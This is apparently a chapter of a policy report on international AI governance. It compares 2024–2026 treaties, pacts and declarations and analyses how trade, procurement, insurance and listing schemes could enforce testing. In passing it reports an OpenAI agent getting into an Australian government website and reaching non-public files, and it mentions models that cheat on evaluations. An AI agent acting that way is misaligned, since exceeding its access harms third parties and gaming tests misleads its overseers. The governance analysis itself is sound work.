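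Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the protocol first, with the aim of including every country eventually. They also argue for making promises early, and give the example of the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies would promise to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of global economic output (about $1.1 trillion). Companies can promise this more easily while nobody earns anything close to it. The same reasoning probably applies to safety limits, since a government will find it easier to forbid a model nobody has built than one a domestic company is already selling.

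The main risk of a framework convention is that states join it and then never agree on strong protocols. Past conventions have a mixed record. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals, only two years later. The climate convention dates from 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol did not take effect until 2005. A 13-year delay would be too long for an AI convention because frontier models change too much in that time.

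The Montreal Protocol also lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without another round of ratification. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the new limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the limits then bind every party. If an AI protocol used this method, its parties could lower its compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and even a state that voted against the change would have to apply it. Adding a new kind of limit, such as one on inference compute, could still require ratification.

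### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included Britain, the United States and the EU. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reports that Canada signed in February 2025 after consulting experts, Indigenous groups and the public.

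The parties must make sure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address risks from private companies, but can choose whether to apply the convention's detailed rules to those companies or take other measures. They must provide for risk assessments and for remedies when AI violates someone's rights, set up effective oversight, and report what they have done to a conference of the parties.

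The convention exempts activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It sets no compute threshold and doesn't require tests of frontier models, so a government could comply fully without examining one.

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, it had more than a dozen signatories but was still not in force. Treaties commonly take this long, so signing one is unlikely to change what developers do the following month.

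### Britain's pacts with the United States and Canada

Pacts between two governments are quicker because they usually need no ratification. The US and UK institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 that, according to the Atlantic Council, emphasized methods and measures for testing models. The two governments also planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model and considered exchanging staff. These plans cover cooperation between two public bodies and include no promise that American companies may give Britain their unreleased models.

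Britain's arrangement with Canada shows how weak the commitments in such pacts can be. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two governments announce their "intent" to cooperate. They say they "will" make it easier to exchange staff and are "working toward" a memorandum. They also say they "will commit" to creating ways to share expertise, which only promises a commitment later.

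Under the statement's most concrete provision, Britain's institute would share its priority access to a public computing resource with the Canadian institute for their joint research. A Canadian researcher could check this by trying to run a job. But the statement doesn't specify a number of hours or a date, so Britain could comply by sharing very little. Canada hadn't yet announced the details of its institute, which may be why the two governments left so much open.

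Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). A pact without legal force can therefore last through changes of government in both countries if both still find it useful.

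### Agreements between institutes and developers

The US institute gained access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the two memoranda of August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) explains that neither is legally binding. If Anthropic released a major model without offering it for testing, the institute could protest and the public might hear about it, but Anthropic would not owe a fine.

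At the time, the companies faced a stricter alternative in SB 1047, an AI safety bill with penalties for violations that California's Assembly had just passed. OpenAI and several other companies had written to lawmakers with concerns about the bill, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for testing to happen at the national level. The governor vetoed the bill a month later. The memoranda were still useful because they let the institute test models that no law then required the companies to hand over. But a company may prefer a memorandum to a law because it can stop cooperating more easily.

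### A warning channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for their governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents. They want to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. As of 16 November the mechanism wasn't operating, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the two sides would use that week's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and share ways of testing advanced AI.

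The hotline between Washington and Moscow began operating about ten weeks after the two governments signed its memorandum in 1963. An annex to the memorandum specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. A hotline for AI incidents would need less hardware, but like an incident registry, it would need a clear definition of an incident. Officials would also have to decide whom to call if an incident happens at night.

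Agreeing to a channel also doesn't oblige a state to use it. The hotline memorandum committed the two powers to keep the line working, but each could decide when to send a message. A treaty can go further and require states to warn each other, and both the United States and China have joined one that does. States negotiated it after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and it requires a government to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. They adopted it five months after the disaster, and it entered into force a month later.

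That speed is encouraging, but other countries detect radiation with their own instruments when it drifts across their borders. They may have no independent sign of an AI incident inside a company's network. A government could keep quiet about one with much less fear of discovery, so a treaty on AI incidents would probably depend more on whistleblowers and on companies reporting to several governments at once.

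### How Britain lost and regained early access

In September 2026 Britain found out how secure its access to American models was. Its AI Security Institute had been testing some of them before release since 2024, starting with models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In July 2026 it was running hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

By then the US government was restricting the most capable models more tightly. Besides suspending two of Anthropic's models, it forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune described the government as acting with few rules and little transparency. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic didn't share the latest version of Mythos with the British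 institute, and gave it no explanation.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a reversal. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that he had succeeded, and the next day he announced in a London speech that Britain would again be able to test leading models before release. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when you rely on somebody else's technology, according to NDTV Profit.

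Accounts differ on how much pressure Washington applied. Bloomberg wrote that the administration "told" the companies to withhold their models, while CNA, citing the Telegraph, reported that it asked them to. The companies may have had no lawful choice if it was an order. If it was only a request, Anthropic could have shared Mythos and decided not to, though after the suspension in June it had good reason to take even a request seriously.

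In either case, Britain couldn't accuse the United States of a breach or take the dispute to court, because the memorandum of April 2024 gave it no right to the models. It also couldn't compel the companies, because the institute tests models with their consent. It could only try to persuade ministers and executives. This is strong evidence that a pact without legal force cannot guarantee access when the developer's home government objects.

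The episode is weaker evidence that such pacts are useless. Britain tested American models under informal arrangements for about two years, more than most countries have managed, and regained its access within weeks. Its good relations with American officials and companies may have helped. But the administration was also becoming more open to oversight, and had announced only days earlier that developers must report security incidents, so the lobbying may have mattered less than Narayan claimed.

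The episode also doesn't prove that a treaty would have preserved Britain's access to the models. Many treaties have national security exceptions, and the United States would almost certainly insist on one. But a treaty with a narrow exception could still have helped. Suppose the two countries had agreed that each "shall" allow its developers to give the other's institute a model 30 days before release, and that a government could delay this by up to 14 days if it gave written reasons. The United States could have checked Mythos first, as it apparently wanted to, but it would have had to explain the delay, and Britain would have known when it would end.

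The difficulty would be greater for an international laboratory. Britain is one of America's closest allies and has the best-funded institute of its kind. A laboratory that also answered to China or to dozens of other governments could expect more objections from Washington and would have fewer supporters there. It would need the developer's home state to consent in writing before a dispute began.

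### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call on 21 September. The 22 signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times notes that the United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list.

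The leaders address nearly all their demands to others. They want developers to have transparent safety protocols, test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They urge governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. In the wording Karadeglija quotes, they ask UN member states to "explore creating" the new institution. A state could do that for years and then decide against it without breaking any promise.

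The Call's strongest part is its demand for mandatory testing, because most of the signatories lead governments that could already propose such a law at home. The Call doesn't commit them to do so or to take any other action, and it sets no deadline. It is useful mainly because it puts 22 leaders on record in favour of verification, which will make it a little harder for them to argue against it once negotiations start.

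### The White House accord

Eight days later, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The US government now officially calls AI in general "super intelligence", not just systems far more capable than people. The executives signed before the government had defined the term. That same day, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, Trump gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition.

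The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Under the one-page accord, each company is expected to have four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into systems without permission
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
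- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The external audit matters most for international standards, but Business Standard notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can apparently choose its own. Google and Meta could therefore both satisfy the accord with results that nobody could compare. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually solve this problem.

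The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Unlike most constitutions, the accord has no court to apply it, and it states no penalty for a company that ignores it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

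That is a little unfair to the board committee and the outside auditor, since both could give directors knowledge of a problem that would be hard to deny later. The text also allows that its measures could become laws or regulations. Microsoft's and AMD's chief executives and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November is the most detailed of the autumn's texts and the only one that governments, developers and research groups signed together. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list published by the Canadian prime minister's office:

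- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four other organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser. The prime ministers of Japan and Britain and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but none of the three countries is on the Canadian list. Global News may have mistaken Japan's attendance for an endorsement.

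The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That seems generous, because at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. They set the Paris summit of February 2025 as their deadline, so anybody could check then which companies had published a framework.

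The text published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with "We reaffirm our shared interest and common responsibility", which commits nobody to anything. The undertakings that follow are more specific. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises them from the French presidency's account:

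| Who | What they undertake |
|---|---|
| All three groups | Build a common framework for evaluation and risk management, using the Network's work; publish non-sensitive results in standard formats; strengthen early warnings and incident reports |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate models; have a way to interrupt a model; strengthen internal oversight |
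| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders; open confidential channels for whistleblowers |

A developer's promise to be able to interrupt its model is fairly easy to check, because an evaluator can ask for a demonstration. The promise to make independent evaluation easier is much looser. A company would keep it by giving evaluators three days with a model instead of two, even if they need a month.

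The common framework would concentrate on loss of control and malicious use, especially hacking and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Of all the undertakings, the public repository could do the most to turn test results into standards, because a common format would make evaluators report the same details even if the signatories never agreed on a pass mark. But the signatories have promised only to "work" towards a repository, as Global News describes it, and the word "non-sensitive" leaves so much to judgement that a developer could label every bad result sensitive. The signatories could limit this by requiring an entry for every test, with the model version, the evaluator and the date, even when the result stays secret. Other governments would then at least know which results to ask about.

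The French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. His objection is strong for the promises about liability and whistleblowers, which governments can keep only by changing their laws or administration. It is weaker for the repository, where readers will be able to see which signatories have published something. The absence of Google and Meta, noted by BetaKit, is a bigger problem for the repository, because a comparison of frontier models would be badly incomplete without theirs.

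### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the United States signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

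This declaration is about protecting sensitive technology and the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on, not about how models behave. The signatories say they will work together to stop theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security, and they agreed to set up working groups on subjects such as security and supply chain cooperation. They announced no penalty for a government that does too little.

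The work on smuggling could still help a future inspectorate, since customs officers tracing smuggled chips need much the same records as inspectors looking for undeclared training runs. South Korea and Japan are also important suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment. But a system built to keep technology away from rivals would be an awkward basis for an inspectorate meant to include them. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by criticising closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reports.

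### The four autumn texts compared

| Text | Signatories | Typical commitment | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 22 political leaders | "Explore" an institution; urge others to test and coordinate | None | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | The US president and six companies | Companies are "expected" to have controls and outside audits; they will meet to develop standards | None announced | None; "morally binding" |
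| Paris Call, 9 November | Six states, ten companies, four other organisations | Build a common framework; publish non-sensitive results | None announced | None announced |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Ten states | "Work together" against theft and smuggling; set up working groups | None announced | None announced |

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates appear in both the first and last rows. A government can therefore ask for a global institution in September and join an American-led group in November without contradicting itself.

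OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. They could save work by asking the outside auditor they need under the accord to report in the format planned in Paris. If they then used the accord's regular meetings to persuade its other signatories to adopt that format, Google's and Meta's results would become comparable too, even if neither company signed the Paris Call.

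## How voluntary agreements can be enforced

None of the autumn's four main texts sets a penalty for breaches, and a treaty with penalties would bind only the states that joined it. Whoever controls something developers need, such as access to customers, chips or insurance, can still enforce a rule by withholding it from those who break the rule. The fourth premise, that breaches can have serious consequences, therefore depends less on an agreement's wording than on who is willing to refuse business to developers that break it.

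### Six ways to make a breach costly

| Measure | Who acts | On what evidence | What it needs from a registry or laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from members' markets | Regulators and customs officers | A missing, failed or withdrawn certificate | A public record of the model version that each certificate covers |
| Public procurement | Officials who buy AI services | A test report submitted with the bid | Reports in a standard format, ready before bids close |
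| Mutual recognition | Regulators who accept a foreign test | The first institute's results and logs | Agreed methods and a right to repeat a sample of the tests |
| Conditions on chips and cloud services | Exporting governments, chip sellers and cloud companies | A licence for the buyer or the training run | A current list of licensed developers that sellers can search |
| Insurance and liability | Insurers, injured people and courts | Test results and incident records from before the harm | Dated entries that nobody can alter later |
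| Public lists of failures | The laboratory, then banks, investors and customers | A finding against published criteria | The right to name those who fail, and a way off the list |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes a ban on goods with AI from uncertified states anywhere in their supply chains. Regulators could enforce this fairly easily against a chatbot, but many products contain a model that the buyer never sees. Forestry has a similar difficulty, since certified timber looks like any other timber, so the Forest Stewardship Council requires a certificate from every company that trades the wood under its label. AI suppliers could pass on a model's permanent identifier in the same way. Nobody could trace every model that helped an engineer design a car, though, so a workable ban would cover only models that run in the finished product or service.

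Exclusion can also be partial. The International Maritime Organization audits how well states apply its shipping rules but can't punish anybody. Other countries' ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that applies the rules poorly, and ships that use its ports risk costly inspections and delays. An AI regulator could similarly make each update from a poorly supervised developer wait for an extra test.

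Governments can set conditions on their own purchases without a treaty and often without a new law. Officials already check the documents in every bid, so a developer without a certificate is unlikely to get past them. The buyers' duty that McKernon and colleagues proposed would require a similar check by private businesses, which probably buy far more AI than governments do.

Mutual recognition is a reward that a developer can lose. If ten countries each required their own $4 million test, a developer would pay $40 million, and recognition of a single test would save it $36 million. The IEC's certification systems forbid members to repeat one another's tests, which also stops governments from using tests to harass foreign companies. Scholefield and colleagues expect AI to need mutual recognition because some tests require access and security clearances that only an institute in the developer's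 own country may get. The developer's government would then be judging its own industry. Chinese aviation law offers a useful safeguard by recognising foreign crew licences only if the issuing state's requirements meet the international minimum.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose conditions would apply before a model exists. States could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI, and governments could stop a company that refused oversight from building up a large stock of chips. Belfield argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The exporters would still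 have to agree not to fill an order that another exporter had refused, a policy that existing export-control groups call "no undercut".

Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. This would extend the condition to companies that rent chips instead of buying them. But a developer would keep the chips and models it already had, so these measures would mostly affect its next model. They also depend on frontier training needing ever more chips, which Belfield acknowledges is an assumption.

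Liability adds a cost after something goes wrong. Trager and colleagues want new penalties because people may struggle even to establish a right to sue over many AI harms under existing American law. A legislature could go further and make a developer that skipped the standard test prove it had taken reasonable care.

Insurers would then have a reason to charge more for untested models. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of damage, and the yearly chance of a full payout is 1 per cent for a tested model and 2 per cent for an untested one. The expected yearly payouts are $10 million and $20 million, so testing would save the developer about $10 million a year in premiums. That would cover the $4 million test but not a long delay or expensive safeguards. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can pay, so insurance and liability are weakest against the largest catastrophes.

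### When compliance pays

A developer that cares only about money complies with an agreement if

q × m × R > c

where R is its yearly revenue, m the share of revenue it earns in member markets, q the chance that a breach leads to exclusion, and c the cost of compliance, including delay. Suppose R is $10 billion and q is 0.5. Compliance costs $300 million, of which $100 million goes on tests and safeguards and $200 million is lost sales while a new model waits a month for its results. The agreement then needs

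m > $300 million ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion) = 0.06

so the members must provide more than 6 per cent of the developer's revenue. A few medium-sized economies could plausibly do that.

The answer depends heavily on q, the chance that somebody notices a breach multiplied by the chance that members act on it. If inspectors notice 30 per cent of breaches and members act on half of those, q is only 0.15 and m has to exceed 20 per cent. Public procurement can work with a much smaller share of the market. If officials spot a missing certificate 95 per cent of the time, government buyers who provide 4 per cent of revenue put $380 million at risk, which is enough.

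A laboratory can improve compliance by working faster. If it returned its results in two weeks instead of a month, the delay would cost $100 million, c would fall to $200 million, and the agreement would need only 4 per cent of the developer's revenue.

Fines look weak by comparison. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be $300 million for this developer, the same as the cost of compliance. With a 50 per cent chance of paying it, the expected fine is $150 million, so the developer would do better to risk the fine than to comply. If the EU provided 20 per cent of the developer's revenue, the same chance of a one-year market ban would mean an expected loss of $1 billion in sales.

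The formula overstates the loss in one way, because a developer that loses customers also stops paying to serve them. If it keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after those costs, m has to exceed 10 per cent. A ban that lasted two years instead of one would lower this threshold to 5 per cent.

### Free models and state-backed developers

A developer that gives its model away has few sales to lose. If it earns $200 million a year from hosting the model for customers, all of them in member countries, a 50 per cent chance of exclusion costs it an expected $100 million, well short of $300 million. Exclusion also wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. Members would have to act against businesses that use the model and platforms that host it, or restrict the supply of chips for the developer's next model.

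Some developers of free models also have another large business. A company that earns billions from advertising in member countries would have a lot to lose if the ban covered its other products, but it would have good grounds to argue in court that its advertising is unrelated to its model.

A state-backed developer can ignore the condition because its government may pay for the loss. With 10 per cent of its revenue in member markets, the developer in the example faces an expected loss of $500 million and should comply. If its government promises to cover 60 per cent of any loss, the developer's own expected loss falls to $200 million and breaking the rule becomes cheaper than complying. A developer that earns 98 per cent of its revenue at home has an expected loss of only $100 million, so it needs no such promise, and a military laboratory has no sales to lose. Members could instead pressure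 the government by restricting chips or general trade, but this would start a dispute between states, with a much greater risk of retaliation.

### When members gain by defecting

The calculation so far assumes that the members act as a single customer that always carries out its threat. Suppose that ten members each provide 3 per cent of the developer's revenue. If all ten would exclude it after a breach, m is 30 per cent and the developer complies. It would still comply if only three were certain to exclude it, but not if only two were. Each government can therefore reason that its own ban makes no difference and keep buying a good model, perhaps at a discount. If eight of them do this, the two remaining bans are too few to make the developer comply.

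Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Every member would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law, and a government that didn't enforce them would lose its certificate and its companies' access to the other members. States that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would have to act together to change them. This is a good answer to free-riding, but it works best on members that export AI or need to import chips, because a country that does neither has little to lose.

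Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key market could lead to a cascade of further departures. Suppose one member provides 8 per cent of the developer's revenue and four others provide 1 per cent each. Together they exceed the 6 per cent needed to change the developer's decision. If the largest leaves, the other four provide only 4 per cent and have little reason to maintain a ban that no longer affects what the developer does.

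There is some evidence that enforcement of this kind works. Scholefield and colleagues cite a finding by Hoffman and others that treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. But states may accept enforcement mainly for rules they already intend to follow, so the finding doesn't show that adding penalties to an AI treaty would change anyone's behaviour.

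### Banks and the grey list

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to write standards against money laundering, and it now also covers terrorist financing. It puts countries on its grey list if their controls have serious weaknesses and they have committed to a plan to fix them, and on its black list if they don't cooperate. Grey-listing doesn't forbid any transaction, but banks enforce the standards because customers in a listed country cost more to check and may get the bank into trouble with its regulator.

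*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion.

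Part of the difference may come from the method, since Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. Some earlier studies found little or no effect, so the size of the penalty remains uncertain. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that leaving the list reversed only 40 to 70 per cent of the decline. Because part of the penalty remains after a country leaves the list, countries have a strong reason to avoid being listed but a weaker reason to reform once they are.

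Countries on the FATF grey list usually try to get off it. The Philippines joined the list in June 2021 and left in February 2025 after completing its plan, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Philippines Removed from FATF Grey List After Three Years* (2025). In October 2025, FATF (2025) removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa. In June 2026, FATF (2026) removed Algeria and Namibia after visiting them, and the US Treasury (2026) reports that Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina were added. One body's finding can also affect penalties imposed by others. When Barbados left the grey list, its attorney general said this cleared the way for it to come off the British and EU blacklists, according to Nation News' *Barbados off FATF grey list* (2024).

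Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their findings don't show a fall in crime. A country can pass the right laws and enforce them badly, which is presumably why FATF's latest round of evaluations puts more weight on results. A grey list for AI would also need to put more weight on results.

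### Airlines and safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground an aircraft, but national regulators can act on its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States.

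Thailand shows how this works. After a poor ICAO audit in early 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published a formal warning in June, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator that year and re-examined its airlines' licences, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

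Larger countries have also faced restrictions. The FAA downgraded India's safety rating in January 2014 and restored it in April 2015. It downgraded Mexico's in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. In June 2025 the EU's list of banned airlines had 169 names, and 142 were there because the EU considered their home regulators inadequate. An airline can therefore lose access to a market because of its government's failures, and the same would be true of an AI developer if members certified states.

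Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and engines must explain much of the decline, so the totals are weak evidence that audits work. The Thai case is stronger evidence, because the government rebuilt its regulator within months of the first restrictions.

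### Medical journals and trial registration

Before 2005, drug companies could run several clinical trials and publish only the favourable ones. In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced they would stop publishing trials that had not been registered at the start. Researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on the main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose 73 per cent, from 13,153 to 22,714.

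The editors had no legal power over researchers or companies, but both wanted to publish in their journals. Checking was also easy, since an editor only had to ask for a registration number. It took longer to get good registry entries than to get entries at all, and at first some companies described their treatments too vaguely for readers to identify them.

A later American law requires many trials to report their results within a year of finishing, with fines that can exceed $10,000 a day. Of 4,209 trials due to report between March 2018 and September 2019, only 41 per cent did so on time, and the government had not fined anybody by then. In this field, a voluntary rule with a reliably enforced penalty worked better than a legal duty with a penalty that nobody applied. The comparison isn't exact, because reporting results is more work than registering a trial.

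### The UN arms register

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991 and asked states to report their imports and exports of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft, each year. Reporting is voluntary, and a state that doesn't report faces no penalty. For 2001, 126 states reported, but in several later years fewer than half as many did. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had included arms sales to Taiwan in its reports, and China resumed only in 2007.

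The register still produced useful information, because a few countries sell most of the world's major weapons. When an exporter reports a shipment of tanks, others learn about it even if the buyer says nothing. Reports from chip makers could be used to trace AI chips in the same way. The register was much less successful at persuading reluctant governments to be open about their own forces.

### Which precedent AI resembles

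In the three cases where behaviour changed, unlike in the case of the arms register, someone controlled something valuable and had their own reason to withhold it. Banks wanted to avoid trouble with their regulators, aviation authorities wanted to prevent crashes, and journal editors could easily fill their pages with registered trials.

A duty to register an AI model resembles trial registration, because a customer can check a registration number in seconds. A testing requirement for a paid AI service is closer to aviation regulation, since the developer wants foreign customers and its home regulator is best placed to supervise it. But an aircraft has to land at an airport, whereas people can reach a banned chatbot through a connection in another country. Aviation authorities can also rely on decades of accident investigations, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to score a model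 that cheats. Rules for military models, and for free models from developers with nothing to sell, have most in common with the arms register.

AI customers also have less reason than banks to refuse a supplier, because a business that uses a capable but untested model gets the benefits, while other people may bear the harm. The buyers' duty or stricter liability would give businesses their own reason to refuse. Governments should probably start with registration, which is easy to check, and then bar models that fail tests from the market once the tests are reliable enough to survive a legal challenge.

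### The trade-law objection

That challenge could come under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which generally forbid members to favour one foreign country's goods or services over another's. Trager and colleagues reply that the rules allow exceptions to protect life, health and a state's essential security interests. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours national rules based on international standards, which an international AI body could write. This argument is stronger for a model built into a car than for an online chatbot, because that agreement covers goods and not services.

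A ban may still have to pass a necessity test. WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that well-designed controls would probably pass. Their scheme looks most vulnerable on the last point, because it would exclude a model made in an uncertified state even if the developer was careful and the model passed every safety test. Members could protect themselves by testing the model instead, which would restrict trade less.

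One solution, suggested by a WTO dispute over shrimp, is to let a developer from an uncertified state bring its model straight to the laboratory. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when they were caught with turtle-safe nets. The United States made its rules more flexible, and the Appellate Body upheld them in 2001. Direct access to the laboratory would give uncertified states less reason to join an AI agreement, but their developers would still have a reason to accept the test.

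The security exception is a riskier defence. Since 2019, WTO panels have claimed the power to review its use, and in 2022 they rejected the American argument that tariffs on steel and aluminium were a matter of national security. The United States refused to accept those rulings. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear new cases, so a losing state can often block a final decision by appealing. A country that bans a major power's AI therefore faces a more immediate danger from retaliation than from a lawsuit.

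There is no global system for settling disputes over AI, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* proposes governing it through free trade agreements. Members could write the laboratory's tests into these agreements, many of which have their own arbitration panels. A state outside the agreements could still complain to the WTO or retaliate.

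## Which states stay out, and why

The United States and China, the governments best placed to retaliate against an AI standard, have also stayed out of the autumn's main calls for one. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so their absence casts serious doubt on the fifth premise, that the states that matter will take part. Both countries did sign the New Delhi summit statement in February 2026, but it contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

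### The United States

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, put the American case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He mainly argued that Americans' elected representatives will make rules for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, MeriTalk reports. According to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he also said that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and wanted international bodies to help countries build their own expertise by sharing best practices. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* quotes him as saying in Delhi in February that countries gain sovereignty by using the best available technology, not by waiting until they can build everything themselves.

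Kratsios's argument about understanding works better against a regulator than against a laboratory, since a laboratory would produce the knowledge that governments lack. He himself counted testing with frontier developers among his government's achievements. His argument about elected representatives is stronger, but developers can harm people who have no say over them. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and reached non-public files, and Australians can't vote for the American officials who oversee OpenAI.

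The US government also believes it is ahead in AI, and a government with a lead has less to gain from shared limits than one that fears falling behind. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the technology's growth, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

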